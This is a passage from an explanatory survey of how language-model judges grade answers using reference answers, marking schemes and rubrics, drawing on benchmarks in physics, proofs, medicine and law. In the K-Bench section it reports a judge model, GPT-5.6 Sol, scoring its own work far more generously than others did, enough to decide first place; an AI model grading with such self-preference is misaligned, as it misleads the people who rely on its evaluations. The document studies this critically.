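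Nearly all of that rise came from removing questions. The model's score equalled about 96 correct answers out of 202 before the audit and 91 out of 116 afterwards. The auditors checked only questions that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on every attempt in a separate set of runs, so they would have missed any reference that was wrong in the same way as the model. The result for CMT-Benchmark, a set of problems in condensed matter theory, is more convincing. The auditors kept 49 of its 50 questions, 29 of them after repairing the question or the reference, and GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 61.0% to 87.2% under the same grading procedure.

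*TheoPhysEval* probably also misses errors that a model shares with the reference, since the researchers describe finding the experts' errors only where a model disagreed. Some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their own problems, which makes shared errors more likely. Checking only the failed responses can therefore raise a strong candidate's score without revealing those errors.

### Incomplete references

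For most open questions, an incomplete reference is a more common problem than a false one. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* studied short factual answers that people had labelled by looking up the facts. Judging 624 of these answers against references produced the 66 strict errors and 5 lenient ones described earlier. In a separate audit of 52 questions, the researchers found that 11 reference lists were partly wrong, and they could not settle three others. One question asked for both the source and the end of a river, but its reference gave only the end.

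On a fresh set of answers, the researchers estimated that about 30% of those marked wrong under the dataset's references were factually correct, while only about 4% of those marked right were factually wrong. A match with the reference was therefore good evidence that an answer was correct, but a mismatch was much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

Overly strict grading can also affect how a system behaves. In a pilot with 141 answers, the researchers used exact matches with the references to choose rules for how confident a model should be. Because exact matching had missed 42% of the correct answers, the chosen rules gave too little confidence to good answers. If the system had given only answers with at least 80% confidence, these rules would have made it withhold 57 more correct answers per 100 than the model's original confidence would have, and only 8 more wrong ones. The effect was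 much smaller on new questions and may have been due to chance.

The judge in *Beyond Case Law*, GPT-4o, was too strict in the same way when it compared responses with official answers about Korean fire-safety law, even though it had generated those responses itself.

One question asked whether a vehicle ramp open to the outside air needed fire detectors. The official answer was that the ramp might fall under an exemption for places such as barns, where air flows in from outside, and that the owner should consult the local fire station. GPT-4o's response listed eight exemptions, including that one. The judge failed the response, but the human raters accepted it. The researchers think the judge penalised the response for being more specific than the official answer, although elsewhere they attribute its strictness to responses that weren't specific enough. There was some reason to fail the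 response, since a list of exemptions that includes high ceilings and bathrooms doesn't tell the owner which one covers a ramp.

The human raters, two of the researchers, also had the relevant legal provisions, so they could check whether the additional exemptions were real. The judge's prompt contained only the question, the official answer and the response, so the judge had to rely on memory. Its instructions were to compare the response with the official answer for completeness.

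### Summaries and single answers

*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* shows that the same kind of help can improve a judge's performance on one task and worsen it on another. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, looked for errors in 310 news summaries in which people had labelled each sentence as accurate or not. The researchers varied whether it also saw the original article, a correct human-written summary, or both.

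The measure is again balanced accuracy, but here the judge flags sentences instead of failing responses. A judge that flags every sentence scores 0.5, the same as guessing.

| What the judge saw besides the summary | Wrong sentences flagged | Correct sentences flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 93% | 80% | 0.565 |
| Reference summary | about 95% | 85% | 0.552 |
| Article | 84% | 31% | 0.769 |
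| Article and reference summary | 93% | 70% | 0.618 |

The reference summary did not help on its own, and adding it to the article more than doubled the false accusations. The researchers attribute this to good summaries selecting different facts. If a sentence reports something from the article that the reference summary omits, the judge can treat the omission as evidence that the sentence is wrong. They also suggest that a judge given both texts relies on the reference because comparing two short summaries is easier than searching an article, but they didn't test this.

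Questions with a single correct answer gave the opposite result. The judge graded 500 pairs of answers, each with one correct answer and one containing a made-up claim. With the reference, it flagged 88.2% of the wrong answers and only 4.4% of the correct ones, a balanced accuracy of 0.919, compared with 0.645 with no help. Adding the reference to the background facts raised the score from 0.852 to about 0.90. Part of the reference's advantage is automatic, because a correct answer to such a question repeats the reference.

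A judge may also be misled by a reference it creates itself. On similar questions, one judge wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers when it saw the question and 20% when it saw the answer alone. The researchers suspect that seeing the question led the judge to produce its own answer and grade against it. The two prompts were also worded differently, which could be another cause.

The summary result comes from one judge and one dataset, and a small language model decided which sentence each complaint referred to. But repeated runs gave nearly the same scores. The proposed explanation also applies at least as strongly to legal and policy answers, where sound responses can differ in their conclusions as well as in the facts they include.

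### Several references, retrieved facts and more generous instructions

One remedy is to supply more references. Suppose half of all sound responses follow one line of argument, 30% another and 20% a third. A judge that requires a match will fail half of the sound responses if it has a reference only for the first line, and 20% if it also has one for the second. Three references would cover them all, but if each has a 5% chance of being wrong, there is a 14% chance that at least one is, and the judge will then pass responses that repeat the error. Adding references works best when experts can list the possible answers, as with two conventions for a physics formula. It is much harder with a legal opinion, where each issue may allow several conclusions.

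Evidence from short answers is not very encouraging. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection*, judges using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a 2026 model, were given every reference answer on the dataset's list. Their error on correct answers still averaged between 16% and 20%, depending on the prompt.

The same paper tests a grader, FactForm, that uses retrieved facts. FactForm accepts a response that matches a reference unless it finds a material error. When there is no match, it uses a short note that a model has compiled from Wikipedia. That model sees only the question when it searches, so the response can't influence which facts it finds. FactForm's average error was 8.2% on correct answers and 7.3% on wrong ones. The best ordinary judge had errors of 19.8% and 2.7%, so FactForm rejected far fewer correct answers but accepted more wrong ones.

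Retrieved facts account for only part of FactForm's improvement. Without them, the average of its two error rates rose from 7.7% to 8.7%, still below the best ordinary judge's 11.2%. The rest of the improvement came from a fixed series of questions, one of which lets the judge use its own knowledge when neither the references nor the note is enough to decide. Plain matching was still more accurate than FactForm on answers that were correct according to the dataset's references.

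Legal facts are harder to retrieve. One question in *Beyond Case Law* is about a "windowless floor". The fire-safety decree defines the term using the floor's area, but a separate building decree explains how to measure that area. A search based on the question is likely to find the first decree and miss the second. The best search method was trained on legal questions and followed citations between provisions, but it still found only 58% of the relevant provisions in its first ten results. A judge that relies on such a search may reject a sound argument because the search missed the rule that supports it.

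When responses are based on a known document, the evaluator can avoid the search by giving the judge that document. In the summary experiment, the judge did best with the article and no reference. Another experiment in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* numbered the source's sentences and required the judge to cite one for each complaint. This reduced false accusations from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and the judge still found almost as many errors.

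The easiest remedy is to tell the judge to accept valid answers that differ from the reference. One of the DeepSeek judges had this instruction, but its average error on correct answers was still 16%. Its prompt also limited it to the supplied evidence, the list of references, so it had little basis for accepting anything else.

If the judge may use its own knowledge, the instruction has more effect but brings back the problems of grading without a reference. Suppose the reference matches half of the correct responses and none of the wrong ones, and that without a reference the judge fails 20% of correct responses and passes 40% of wrong ones. If the judge must require a match, it fails 50% of the correct responses and passes no wrong ones. If it can decide the mismatches itself, it fails 10% of the correct responses but passes 40% of the wrong ones. When 60 of 100 responses are correct,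 letting the judge decide reduces errors from 30 to 22. When only 20 are correct, it increases them from 10 to 34. The instruction is therefore riskiest on hard questions, where most responses are wrong and the judge is least able to recognise a valid alternative.

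## How a rubric turns one judgment into many

A reference answer shows the judge one good response, while a rubric can allow for many. The judge decides whether the response being graded meets each criterion in the rubric, and simple arithmetic turns those decisions into a score.

### Kinds of rubric

A generic rubric applies the same criteria, such as accuracy, reasoning and clarity, to every question. A task-specific rubric lists what the answer to one question should contain. For a problem with a known solution, the rubric can assign points to particular steps, and is then called a marking scheme.

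Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, give an example from the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad. The problem is to prove that a certain polynomial has a root that isn't a real number. Under the marking scheme, a proof can earn up to seven points: one for reducing the problem to its simplest case, two for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position, two for deducing that a third polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row, and two for proving that the roots of such a polynomial can't all be real and distinct. A proof that gets the last step wrong can earn at most five, and merely stating a theorem earns nothing.

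### From criteria to a score

The usual score for a task-specific rubric is

score = total points of the criteria the response meets / total of the positive points

Suppose a client asks whether she can still sue over a faulty boiler, and a lawyer has written four criteria for judging the answer. A negative criterion describes an error, and by convention a response "meets" it by making that error.

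| Criterion | Points | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| States the correct time limit for suing | 5 | Yes |
| Applies it to the date she bought the boiler | 3 | No |
| Tells her which records to keep | 2 | Yes |
| Tells her, wrongly, that she can sue only the manufacturer | −4 | Yes |

The response scores (5 + 2 − 4) / 10, or 3/10. If the judge misses the penalty for the wrong advice about the manufacturer but gets the other three decisions right, the score more than doubles to 7/10.

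When a rubric includes penalties, a judge that is too ready to answer "yes" can be harsh as well as lenient. It raises the score on the first three criteria but lowers it on the fourth. Penalty criteria are common. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's AI-written search summaries, used 41,180 criteria from the medical benchmark HealthBench, and about 30% of them described content to avoid.

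The formula lets strengths make up for mistakes, so a response can give dangerous advice and still score well. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese clinical cases, calls this compensatory scoring and uses a threshold instead. The limits in the olympiad scheme serve a similar purpose, since a proof with a flawed last step cannot score above 5, however good the rest is.

### Why smaller questions might help

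Deciding whether a response states a particular time limit is easier than deciding how good the whole response is. Splitting the judgment into such criteria helps only if the judge can settle each one separately and the total score roughly matches the quality of the answer. *LexRubric* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of Chinese legal questions, therefore required experts to write criteria that each test one requirement, have a yes-or-no answer, and don't depend on other criteria or outside documents.

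Splitting the judgment also lets random mistakes partly cancel within a single response, but mistakes from leniency all raise the score. Suppose a response meets 12 of 20 criteria worth one point each. A judge that gets each decision wrong 10% of the time gives it an average of 11.6 points. A judge that wrongly passes 20% of the criteria the response fails, but makes no other mistakes, gives it an average of 13.6.

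A rubric can also supply knowledge that the judge lacks. In one LexRubric question, a car owner mortgaged the car to B, who registered the mortgage. The owner later handed the car to C as a pledge. D then repaired the car and kept it because nobody paid the bill. The question is who gets paid first. The rubric gives 8 points for stating that D's right comes first, 8 for putting B ahead of C because B registered earlier, and 10 for the complete order of D, B and C. A judge with these criteria doesn't need to know Chinese property law. The rubric does much the same job as a reference answer, and it too depends on its author being right and anticipating what a good response might say.

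This rubric also shows how hard it is to write independent criteria. One criterion combines two requirements, citing Article 456 of the Civil Code and stating that D's right comes first, and the next gives points for the same priority again. A response that put D last would be marked down several times for one legal mistake, because it would lose the points for that priority and for the complete order, and would also incur a penalty for reversing the priority. The sample response got every priority right but earned nothing on three criteria that required article numbers.

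Finally, a rubric makes the reasons for a score easier to inspect. An evaluator who doubts a score of 3/10 can check the criteria the response failed. This assumes that the judge's recorded decisions rest on what the response says. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) warn in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* that a judge's written explanation may not reflect how it reached the score. Their system, RULERS, therefore requires the judge to cite evidence from the response, and a program checks these citations where it can. This catches invented evidence, but a real quotation may still not show that the response meets the criterion.

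### ProofBench

The most direct comparison of rubrics with reference answers comes from ProofBench, the set of graded proofs that Ma and colleagues built. Its 145 problems come from six competitions held between 2022 and 2025, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, a contest for North American undergraduates. Three models from 2025 (o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) each wrote a proof for every problem, 435 in all.

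Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote a marking scheme for each problem, based on existing solutions. Five experts with national-olympiad or Putnam-level experience used the schemes to score the proofs from 0 to 7. For the 41% of proofs that more than one expert scored, the scores were within a point of each other 87.5% of the time. The experts resolved larger differences by discussion.

Six judges from 2024 and 2025 graded the same proofs with no help, with a reference solution, with the marking scheme, or with both. The table shows how many points their scores were from the experts' on average.

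| Judge | No help | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Every judge graded more accurately with a marking scheme than with a reference solution. The solution barely reduced DeepSeek-R1's error, while the scheme more than halved it. A solution shows what a complete proof looks like but not how many points a partial proof deserves, and many of the graded proofs were incomplete or wrong.

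Ma and colleagues found that o3 had trouble judging partial progress without a reference solution or grading scheme. It scored proofs that experts had given 0 to 2 points an average of 1.7 points too high. For proofs that experts had given 5 to 7 points, its scores were 0.8 points lower than when it had both documents. It called one proof for a Putnam problem essentially correct and gave it 7 points, but with both documents it found that an inequality in the proof didn't always hold and gave it 1. The researchers read the 20 proofs on which o3's two scores differed most and found that 80% looked sophisticated but had fundamental logical errors.

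The scheme made o3's scores more accurate but only slightly improved its ranking of the proofs. Kendall's tau measures how closely a judge's ranking of the three proofs of each problem matches the experts' ranking, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. With the scheme alone, o3's average error fell by more than a third, but its tau rose only from 0.44 to 0.48. For DeepSeek-R1, the scheme also greatly improved the ranking, raising tau from 0.10 to 0.45.

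Only o3 did best with both documents, perhaps because it was about 0.4 points too strict on average with the scheme alone. Adding the solution raised every judge's scores, by between 0.3 and 0.8 points. This brought o3's average almost exactly into line with the experts', but most of the other judges were already too lenient and became more so. For o3, GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, the difference between the last two columns is small compared with the uncertainty in each figure. An evaluator who has a good scheme probably loses little by leaving the solution out.

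A marking scheme doesn't make a weak judge adequate. Llama 3.1 70B, a model from 2024, was still off by 3.2 points on a seven-point scale even with the scheme. Much smaller models can match a short answer to a reference, but judging whether a proof has established a lemma still requires mathematical ability.

The gains in ProofBench are much larger than the slight improvement from similar help on the olympiad solutions with planted errors. The two studies used different measures, but the kind of proof probably matters too. A solution with a planted error may be otherwise complete, so the judge mainly has to find the error. A list of the points each step earns helps more when the judge has to decide how far an unfinished proof got.

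Fine-grained scores help when choosing among several proofs. In a separate test, o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems, and judges based on o3 tried to pick the best one for each problem. A judge that could only pass or fail each proof picked proofs with an average expert score of 2.48. The best judge that gave finer scores, which had both documents and took the median of five repeated grades, averaged 4.14. Always choosing the best proof would have averaged 4.62.

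### Strict and flexible instructions

A judge's instructions also need to specify how literally to apply the scheme. Ma and colleagues gave three judges both documents and compared two instructions. The flexible one allowed the judges to give equivalent points for a valid alternative method, while the strict one required them to penalise any departure from the scheme.

| Judge | Average error, flexible / strict | Average score above or below experts, flexible / strict | Kendall's tau, flexible / strict |
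|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.96 / 1.10 | −0.01 / −0.30 | 0.50 / 0.46 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.34 / 1.23 | +0.63 / +0.32 | 0.53 / 0.48 |
| o4-mini | 1.37 / 1.27 | +0.76 / +0.40 | 0.48 / 0.44 |

The strict instruction lowered every judge's scores by about 0.3 or 0.4 points, which helped the two lenient judges and hurt o3, whose average was already right. This shift is a simpler explanation for at least part of the pattern than the researchers' conclusion that stronger judges can apply a scheme flexibly while weaker ones need firmer guidance. The instruction also made all three judges slightly worse at ranking the proofs. An evaluator who wanted only to correct leniency could instead subtract a constant from the scores, without telling the judge to penalise valid alternative methods.

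Splitting the grading into stages also had mixed results. When judges first decided whether a proof was correct and listed its errors, then chose a score, the average scoring error fell from 1.37 to 1.25 points for o4-mini but rose from 0.96 to 1.07 for o3.

The combined o3 judge still scored about 11% of the proofs more than a point too high and 12% more than a point too low. It sometimes rewarded a proof whose sections followed the marking scheme even though its central claim was false. It could also penalize one flaw twice, by withholding the points for several steps and then making a general deduction for a major error, which reduced some partly correct proofs to 0.

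### Experts who used the same schemes

As on BFF-Bench, the experts and the judges worked from the same material, which may explain some of their agreement. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, and the experts considered about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality. While grading, the experts could also look at an AI-written judgment of each proof, which may have moved their scores closer to a model's.

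Ma and colleagues tested the effect of the shared schemes by giving o3 new ones along with the reference solution. Its average error was 0.96 points with the original schemes, 1.16 with a fresh set written by Gemini, and 1.20 with a set written by o3. With the solution and no scheme at all, it was 1.33. The new schemes therefore provided between a third and a half of the benefit that the originals had added to the solution. (The paper calls the original schemes "human-provided" in this comparison, which is misleading.)

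The rest of the benefit depended on using the experts' schemes. That isn't entirely a fault, since whether a lemma deserves one point or two is partly arbitrary, and two human markers using different allocations would also disagree. The new schemes may also have been worse than the originals. But ProofBench gives only weak evidence that o3 with a scheme would come within a point of an expert who had never seen that scheme. The experts were told to treat the scheme as a guide and to credit other valid methods, which reduces the problem somewhat.

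### Physicians

HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, applies task-specific rubrics on a much larger scale. 262 physicians wrote 48,562 criteria for its 5,000 health conversations, with a median of 11 per conversation. GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025, judges whether a response meets each criterion.

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1's judgments with 60,896 physician judgments on 29,511 combinations of a response and a criterion. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709 on OpenAI's measure, macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "met" and "not met". A judge that called every criterion met would have scored about 0.44, because physicians marked 77% of them as met. Agreement between GPT-4.1 and physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, as did agreement between physicians. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026), in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, analysed the same physician judgments and found that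 physicians disagreed on 22.5% of the combinations.

So GPT-4.1 agreed with the physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, which was not very well. Borgohain and Mariathas found that very little of the variation came from some physicians being stricter than others. Physicians were more than twice as likely to disagree when the conversation lacked information or was ambiguously worded, while genuine uncertainty in medicine made no difference. But missing information and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, so rewriting the conversations would not remove most of the disagreement.

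Despite its size, the check covered only 34 criteria that many conversations share, such as whether a response refers an emergency correctly. Most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to one conversation. In the sample used for *Does the Citation Matter?*, these made up 85% of the criteria. They contain most of the knowledge that physicians wrote in advance, and the check gives only indirect evidence of how well GPT-4.1 applies them.

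Two judges can also agree with physicians about equally well and still give quite different scores. *MeditronFO* (2026) used Gemma-4-31B to grade HealthBench responses. Measured against physicians' judgments, Gemma reached a macro-F1 of 0.698, nearly the same as GPT-4.1's. But it gave gpt-oss-120b a score 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 had given it in OpenAI's evaluation, and 11.6 points higher on a set of hard conversations. The difference between the judges also varied by type of criterion, so a single correction couldn't remove it. HealthBench scores from different judges are therefore not comparable, even if both judges have passed the same check against physicians.

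Physicians can disagree widely about the score of a single response. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, pairs of physicians judged responses from three 2026 models. They agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, a kappa of 0.512. Their overall scores for the same response differed by 0.235 on average, where 1 is the total of the positive points.

### Lawyers

Chen and colleagues tested a model judge on criteria specific to each question, which the HealthBench check left out. LexRubric has 649 questions, taken from real requests for legal advice and from exam-style problems, and 12,337 criteria, each worth between −10 and 10 points. Three legal experts graded six models' responses to 50 of the questions. The judge, the 2026 model Qwen3.6-27B, agreed on average with each expert on 79.36% of the criteria, with a kappa of 0.589.

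Although the judge differed from an expert on about one criterion in five, it ordered 90% of the pairs of models the same way. Averaging can produce this result. Suppose a judge gets 20% of criteria wrong at random, in both directions, and all criteria are worth the same. A model that really meets 75% of them would score 65%, and one that meets 65% would score 59%, so the gap shrinks from 10 points to 6. But with 19 criteria per question and 50 questions, each model's score is based on about 950 decisions, and chance would rarely reverse the order. On a single question, chance would typically move the score by about 9 points. The same judge can therefore be reliable enough to rank models but too unreliable to grade one client's answer.

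Three other judges, GLM-5.1, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5, agreed even more closely with Qwen3.6-27B, each ordering about 99% of model pairs the same way it did. That comparison covered 18 models, some of them very weak, so many of the pairs were easy to order.

How Chen and colleagues refined the rubrics probably helped too. They had three Qwen3 models of different sizes answer each question, and flagged its rubric if the scores clearly contradicted the order of size or barely differed. Experts approved every revision, and the researchers dropped questions that still didn't separate the models. This process makes LexRubric good at telling strong models from weak ones, but it may have removed questions on which a larger model really did give a worse answer. Agreement on the criteria also doesn't establish that lawyers would prefer the answers with higher totals.

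### One prompt or many

Even a good rubric leaves open whether the judge should apply all of it at once. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, compared five methods of applying a rubric.

In the simplest method, the judge read the whole rubric and gave a score in a single step. When experts had already listed the items an answer needed, a second method checked each item in a separate call and added up the results. When the rubric described overall quality instead, o4-mini broke it into smaller criteria, and a program set their weights using artificial examples. Of the remaining two methods, one had a model rewrite the rubric in more detail, and the other used a program called DSPy to search for a better prompt.

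Five judges (GPT-4.1, GPT-4o, their mini versions and Claude 3.5 Haiku) graded four sets of work that people had already graded. The sets were 235 school essays; 48 answers to specialist biology questions; 70 attempts by AI agents to order DNA through a supplier's software; and 596 responses to harmful requests, graded for how far the model complied. The table gives the average error across the five judges as a share of the scale. "Split" means separate items for the biology and DNA tasks, and o4-mini's smaller criteria for the other two.

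| Task | Whole rubric | Split | Rewritten | DSPy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School essays | 0.129 | 0.156 | 0.135 | 0.258 |
| Harmful requests | 0.119 | 0.257 | 0.454 | 0.205 |
| Biology questions | 0.168 | 0.146 | 0.182 | 0.215 |
| DNA orders | 0.058 | 0.092 | 0.117 | 0.190 |

Using the whole rubric at once gave the lowest error on three of the four tasks. The exception was the biology questions, where some answers needed as many as 22 items. On those questions, checking items separately helped Claude 3.5 Haiku and the two mini models, but GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did slightly worse. With only 48 answers, most of these differences could be due to chance. Dev and colleagues suggest that smaller models struggle to handle many criteria in one prompt.

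Some of the worst results seem to come from broken prompts. With the rewritten rubric for harmful requests, four of the five judges had errors of 0.436 or 0.437. Such different judges would be unlikely to have nearly identical errors unless the prompt had led them to give almost every response the same score. These results therefore don't show that every rewritten rubric would fail.

Every method in the RAND comparison used a rubric, so the results aren't evidence against rubrics themselves. Splitting did worst on the harmful requests, where a model had invented the smaller criteria and fitted their weights to artificial data. People had graded the essays by overall impression, so a sum of partial scores wouldn't necessarily be on the same scale. The experiment didn't test whether experts' own criteria, such as LexRubric's, work better when applied one at a time. It also left out reasoning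 models, and all five judges are now old.

Hong and colleagues also found, with another set of school essays, that splitting the judgment helped the weaker judge more. They measured agreement with human scores using a form of kappa that penalises large differences more heavily. GPT-4o reached 0.44 when it gave one overall score, 0.45 with a checklist and 0.49 when it scored separate qualities. For Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, the figures were 0.20, 0.32 and 0.42.

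RULERS raised both models much further, to 0.71 and 0.68. It fixes one checklist for the whole task, requires evidence, and uses 200 essays with human scores to convert the judge's decisions to the human scale. The conversion gave it an advantage over the other methods in this comparison, but Hong and colleagues report that in further tests conversion alone didn't explain the gain.

### Eight criteria for every task

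Task-specific criteria are expensive. Chen and colleagues spent about $154,000, or roughly $177 per question, to have experts write reference answers and rubrics for 872 questions, and kept only 649 of them. It is also impossible to write such criteria for questions that nobody has seen yet. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a generic rubric to grade AI agents on real scientific requests.

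They drew 178 requests at random from a commercial platform for scientific work and gave each to nine models in August 2026. Three judges (GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.8 Max and Grok 4.5) scored every result from 0 to 10 on eight dimensions:

- task fulfilment
- scientific accuracy
- reasoning
- use of tools
- handling of data
- quality of the files produced
- communication
- honesty about results and limits

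They also gave an overall score. A score of 8 meant work that a scientist in the field would accept with minor edits.

The judges ranked the nine models almost identically, with a concordance of 0.955, where 1 is perfect agreement. But their average overall scores differed, at 5.4, 6.2 and 6.4. No model reached the threshold of 8 on the strictest judge's average scores, while the other two judges each put two models above it. No person scored any of the work, so nobody knows which judge applied that threshold as a scientist would.

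Scores for scientific accuracy differed most between judges, by 1.47 points on average, compared with 0.59 for communication. A generic accuracy criterion doesn't specify which claims are correct, so the judge is limited by its own knowledge, as in reference-free grading. It can assess structure and length from the text itself.

Two of the judges were also candidates. Brueckner and colleagues estimated self-preference as

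(own score − average score for others), by the judge itself − the same difference, by the other judges

The result was 0.11 points for Grok 4.5 and 0.83 for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 Sol was the strictest judge but much less strict with itself, and the only one to rank itself first. It gave Claude Opus 5 an average of 6.40, while the other two judges gave it 8.15 and 8.29. GPT-5.6 Sol led Claude Opus 5 by only 0.42 points in the pooled scores, so its self-preference was large enough to decide first place. Self-preference had hardly affected the proof grades in *QEDBench*, where judges had a rubric for each problem. Generic dimensions may allow more self-preference, but the models and tasks differed too much to be sure.

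Broad criteria can also reduce agreement with experts. *RubricsTree* (2026) compared a detailed set of health criteria with a list of broad principles already used in industry. On advice from personal health assistants, agreement with a panel of six experts had a kappa of 0.431 with the principles and 0.787 with the detailed criteria. The improvement was smallest for advice about symptoms, from 0.540 to 0.724.

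### Showing the judge an expert's marks

Even with detailed criteria, a judge must decide how strictly to apply them. A criterion such as "explains the main risks" has no obvious threshold, so two judges can apply different standards throughout the same rubric. *Xpertbench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, tries to resolve this with an example.

XpertBench has 1,346 professional tasks in fields including finance, law, medicine and engineering. One task is to compare two American defence companies, including the ratio of new orders to sales and the profit margin of each division. Claude Opus 4.1 or Gemini 2.5 Pro drafted the grading criteria for each task, and experts revised them and gave each criterion a weight from 1 to 10. Most tasks have at least 15 criteria.

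For 245 of the tasks, experts also marked GPT-5's response on every criterion and explained each decision, and senior experts checked the marks. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reads this marked response before it grades another model's response to the same task. The researchers call the method ShotJudge.

The judge has to rely heavily on this help. Gemini 2.5 Pro came last of 14 models when it attempted the same tasks itself, with 38.2%, so it was grading many responses better than any it could write. The example may show it how much detail an expert expects, which a list of criteria often leaves vague. But it could also lead the judge to mark down a good response for taking a different approach from GPT-5's.

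The researchers found that ShotJudge agreed with experts about which response was better 52 percentage points more often than it disagreed. If there were no ties, it agreed 76% of the time. They report that it did significantly better than the same kind of judge without an example, but give no figures for that comparison.

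## What rubrics fail to capture

A rubric score measures the quality of an analysis only if quality is a weighted sum of criteria that somebody can write in advance:

quality = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₙcₙ

Here each c is 1 if the response meets that criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and each w is the number of points the criterion is worth. The score is accurate only if the list includes everything that matters and each criterion is worth the same amount whatever else the response contains. Professional advice often doesn't meet these conditions. Proofs often come close enough, which helps explain why marking schemes improved the grading of proofs so much.

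### Two legal memos

Suppose a company asks its lawyer how to recover $60,000 from a customer. The rubric gives 3 points for showing that the customer broke the contract, 2 for the time limit for suing, 3 for calculating the debt with interest, and 2 for answering the customer's complaint that the goods arrived late. A memo does all of this correctly and recommends suing.

The file also shows that the customer is nearly insolvent and has offered to pay $45,000 now. If suing costs $20,000 and has a 30% chance of recovering the full $60,000, it loses the client $2,000 on average (0.3 × 60,000 − 20,000). The memo scores 10/10, but its advice would leave the client $47,000 worse off on average than accepting the offer.

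The rubric's author could add a criterion worth 5 points for weighing the offer against the lawsuit. The memo would then score 10/15, the same as a memo that rightly recommends accepting the offer but leaves out the time limit and the interest. Because the points are added together, those for routine items can make up for a bad decision.

A stricter rule avoids this by passing a response only if it meets every criterion. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) uses this rule on 75 prompts, and the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, passes 40.4% of them. But the rule makes the grade very sensitive to small judging errors. With 20 criteria, a judge that wrongly fails 2% of the criteria a response meets would reject about a third of perfect responses (1 − 0.98²⁰). The rule would also have passed the memo under the original rubric, because the memo met every criterion.

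Rubrics can also fail in the opposite way, by giving a good memo a low score. Suppose a client wants to leave a supply contract, and the rubric's author expects an argument about late deliveries. The rubric gives 3 points for identifying them, 4 for showing that they amount to a serious breach, and 3 for recommending a notice of termination. A memo instead points out that the contract expired last month, because it had to be renewed in writing and neither side did so. The client can therefore leave without alleging a breach, but the memo scores 0 because the rubric gives no points for this argument.

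The author could also give points for "any other valid argument", but the judge would then have to decide for itself what is valid, as in reference-free grading. Revising the rubric after reading the memo is often sensible, but it means regrading the earlier responses and admitting that nobody could write the whole list in advance.

### Thirty legal tasks, graded two ways

Invented memos show that the assumption can fail, but not how often. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption by having lawyers grade the same kinds of work with rubrics and with pairwise preferences. The 30 tasks came from Harvey, a legal AI company, and included drafting counterarguments to a brief and explaining to a client what it may do between signing and closing a merger. Legal experts wrote a rubric of 2 to 26 criteria for each task, and other experts reviewed it.

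Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, wrote the outputs at three quality levels. Its prompt asked for "excellent", "good" or "intermediate" work on six dimensions: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. It wrote 50 versions at each level for each task, so that no result would depend on one unusually good or bad output.

Fifty-one lawyers, with a median of ten years' experience, then graded the work. For any one task, a lawyer saw one output from each level and either scored all three with the rubric or compared them in pairs, with no ties allowed. They gave 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 preferences.

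For each task, the researchers combined the lawyers' judgments into a ranking of the three levels and calculated its rank correlation with the intended order. A ranking that matches the intended order scores 1, one with two neighbouring levels swapped scores 0.5, and the reverse order scores −1. The correlation averaged 0.908 for preferences and 0.150 for rubrics across the 30 tasks. The lawyers took a median of 1.92 minutes to give a preference and 4.73 minutes to give a rubric score.

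The two correlations exaggerate the difference between individual preferences and rubric scores because they pool many lawyers' judgments. A single preference matched the intended order 66.9% of the time, and a pair of rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half a match. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task. If their judgments were independent, a majority of 17 would be right about 93% of the time at the first rate, but only about 64% of the time at the second.

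The time saved by pairwise comparison disappears as the number of outputs grows. At the median times, the 15 comparisons needed for six outputs would take about 28 minutes, the same as six rubric scores. An evaluator with many outputs would have to skip some comparisons to save any time.

The rubrics did poorly mainly because most criteria didn't distinguish the levels. When the researchers compared outputs from two levels on a single criterion, both received the same points about three quarters of the time. Excellent outputs scored higher than intermediate ones in 14.1% of these comparisons and lower in 10.5%. The lawyers' scores were spread across the whole range, so the rubrics weren't simply too easy. Removing penalties made little difference.

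### Model judges on the same tasks

GPT-5.4, a 2026 model, also did better with preferences than with rubrics. Its rank correlation with the intended order was 0.421 for preferences and −0.250 for rubrics, so its rubric scores tended to put the levels in the wrong order. Its average points show why (the last row follows from the other two):

| | Intermediate | Good | Excellent |
|---|---|---|---|
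| Points earned | 9.4 | 9.9 | 10.3 |
| Points deducted | 1.9 | 2.3 | 3.0 |
| Total | 7.5 | 7.6 | 7.3 |

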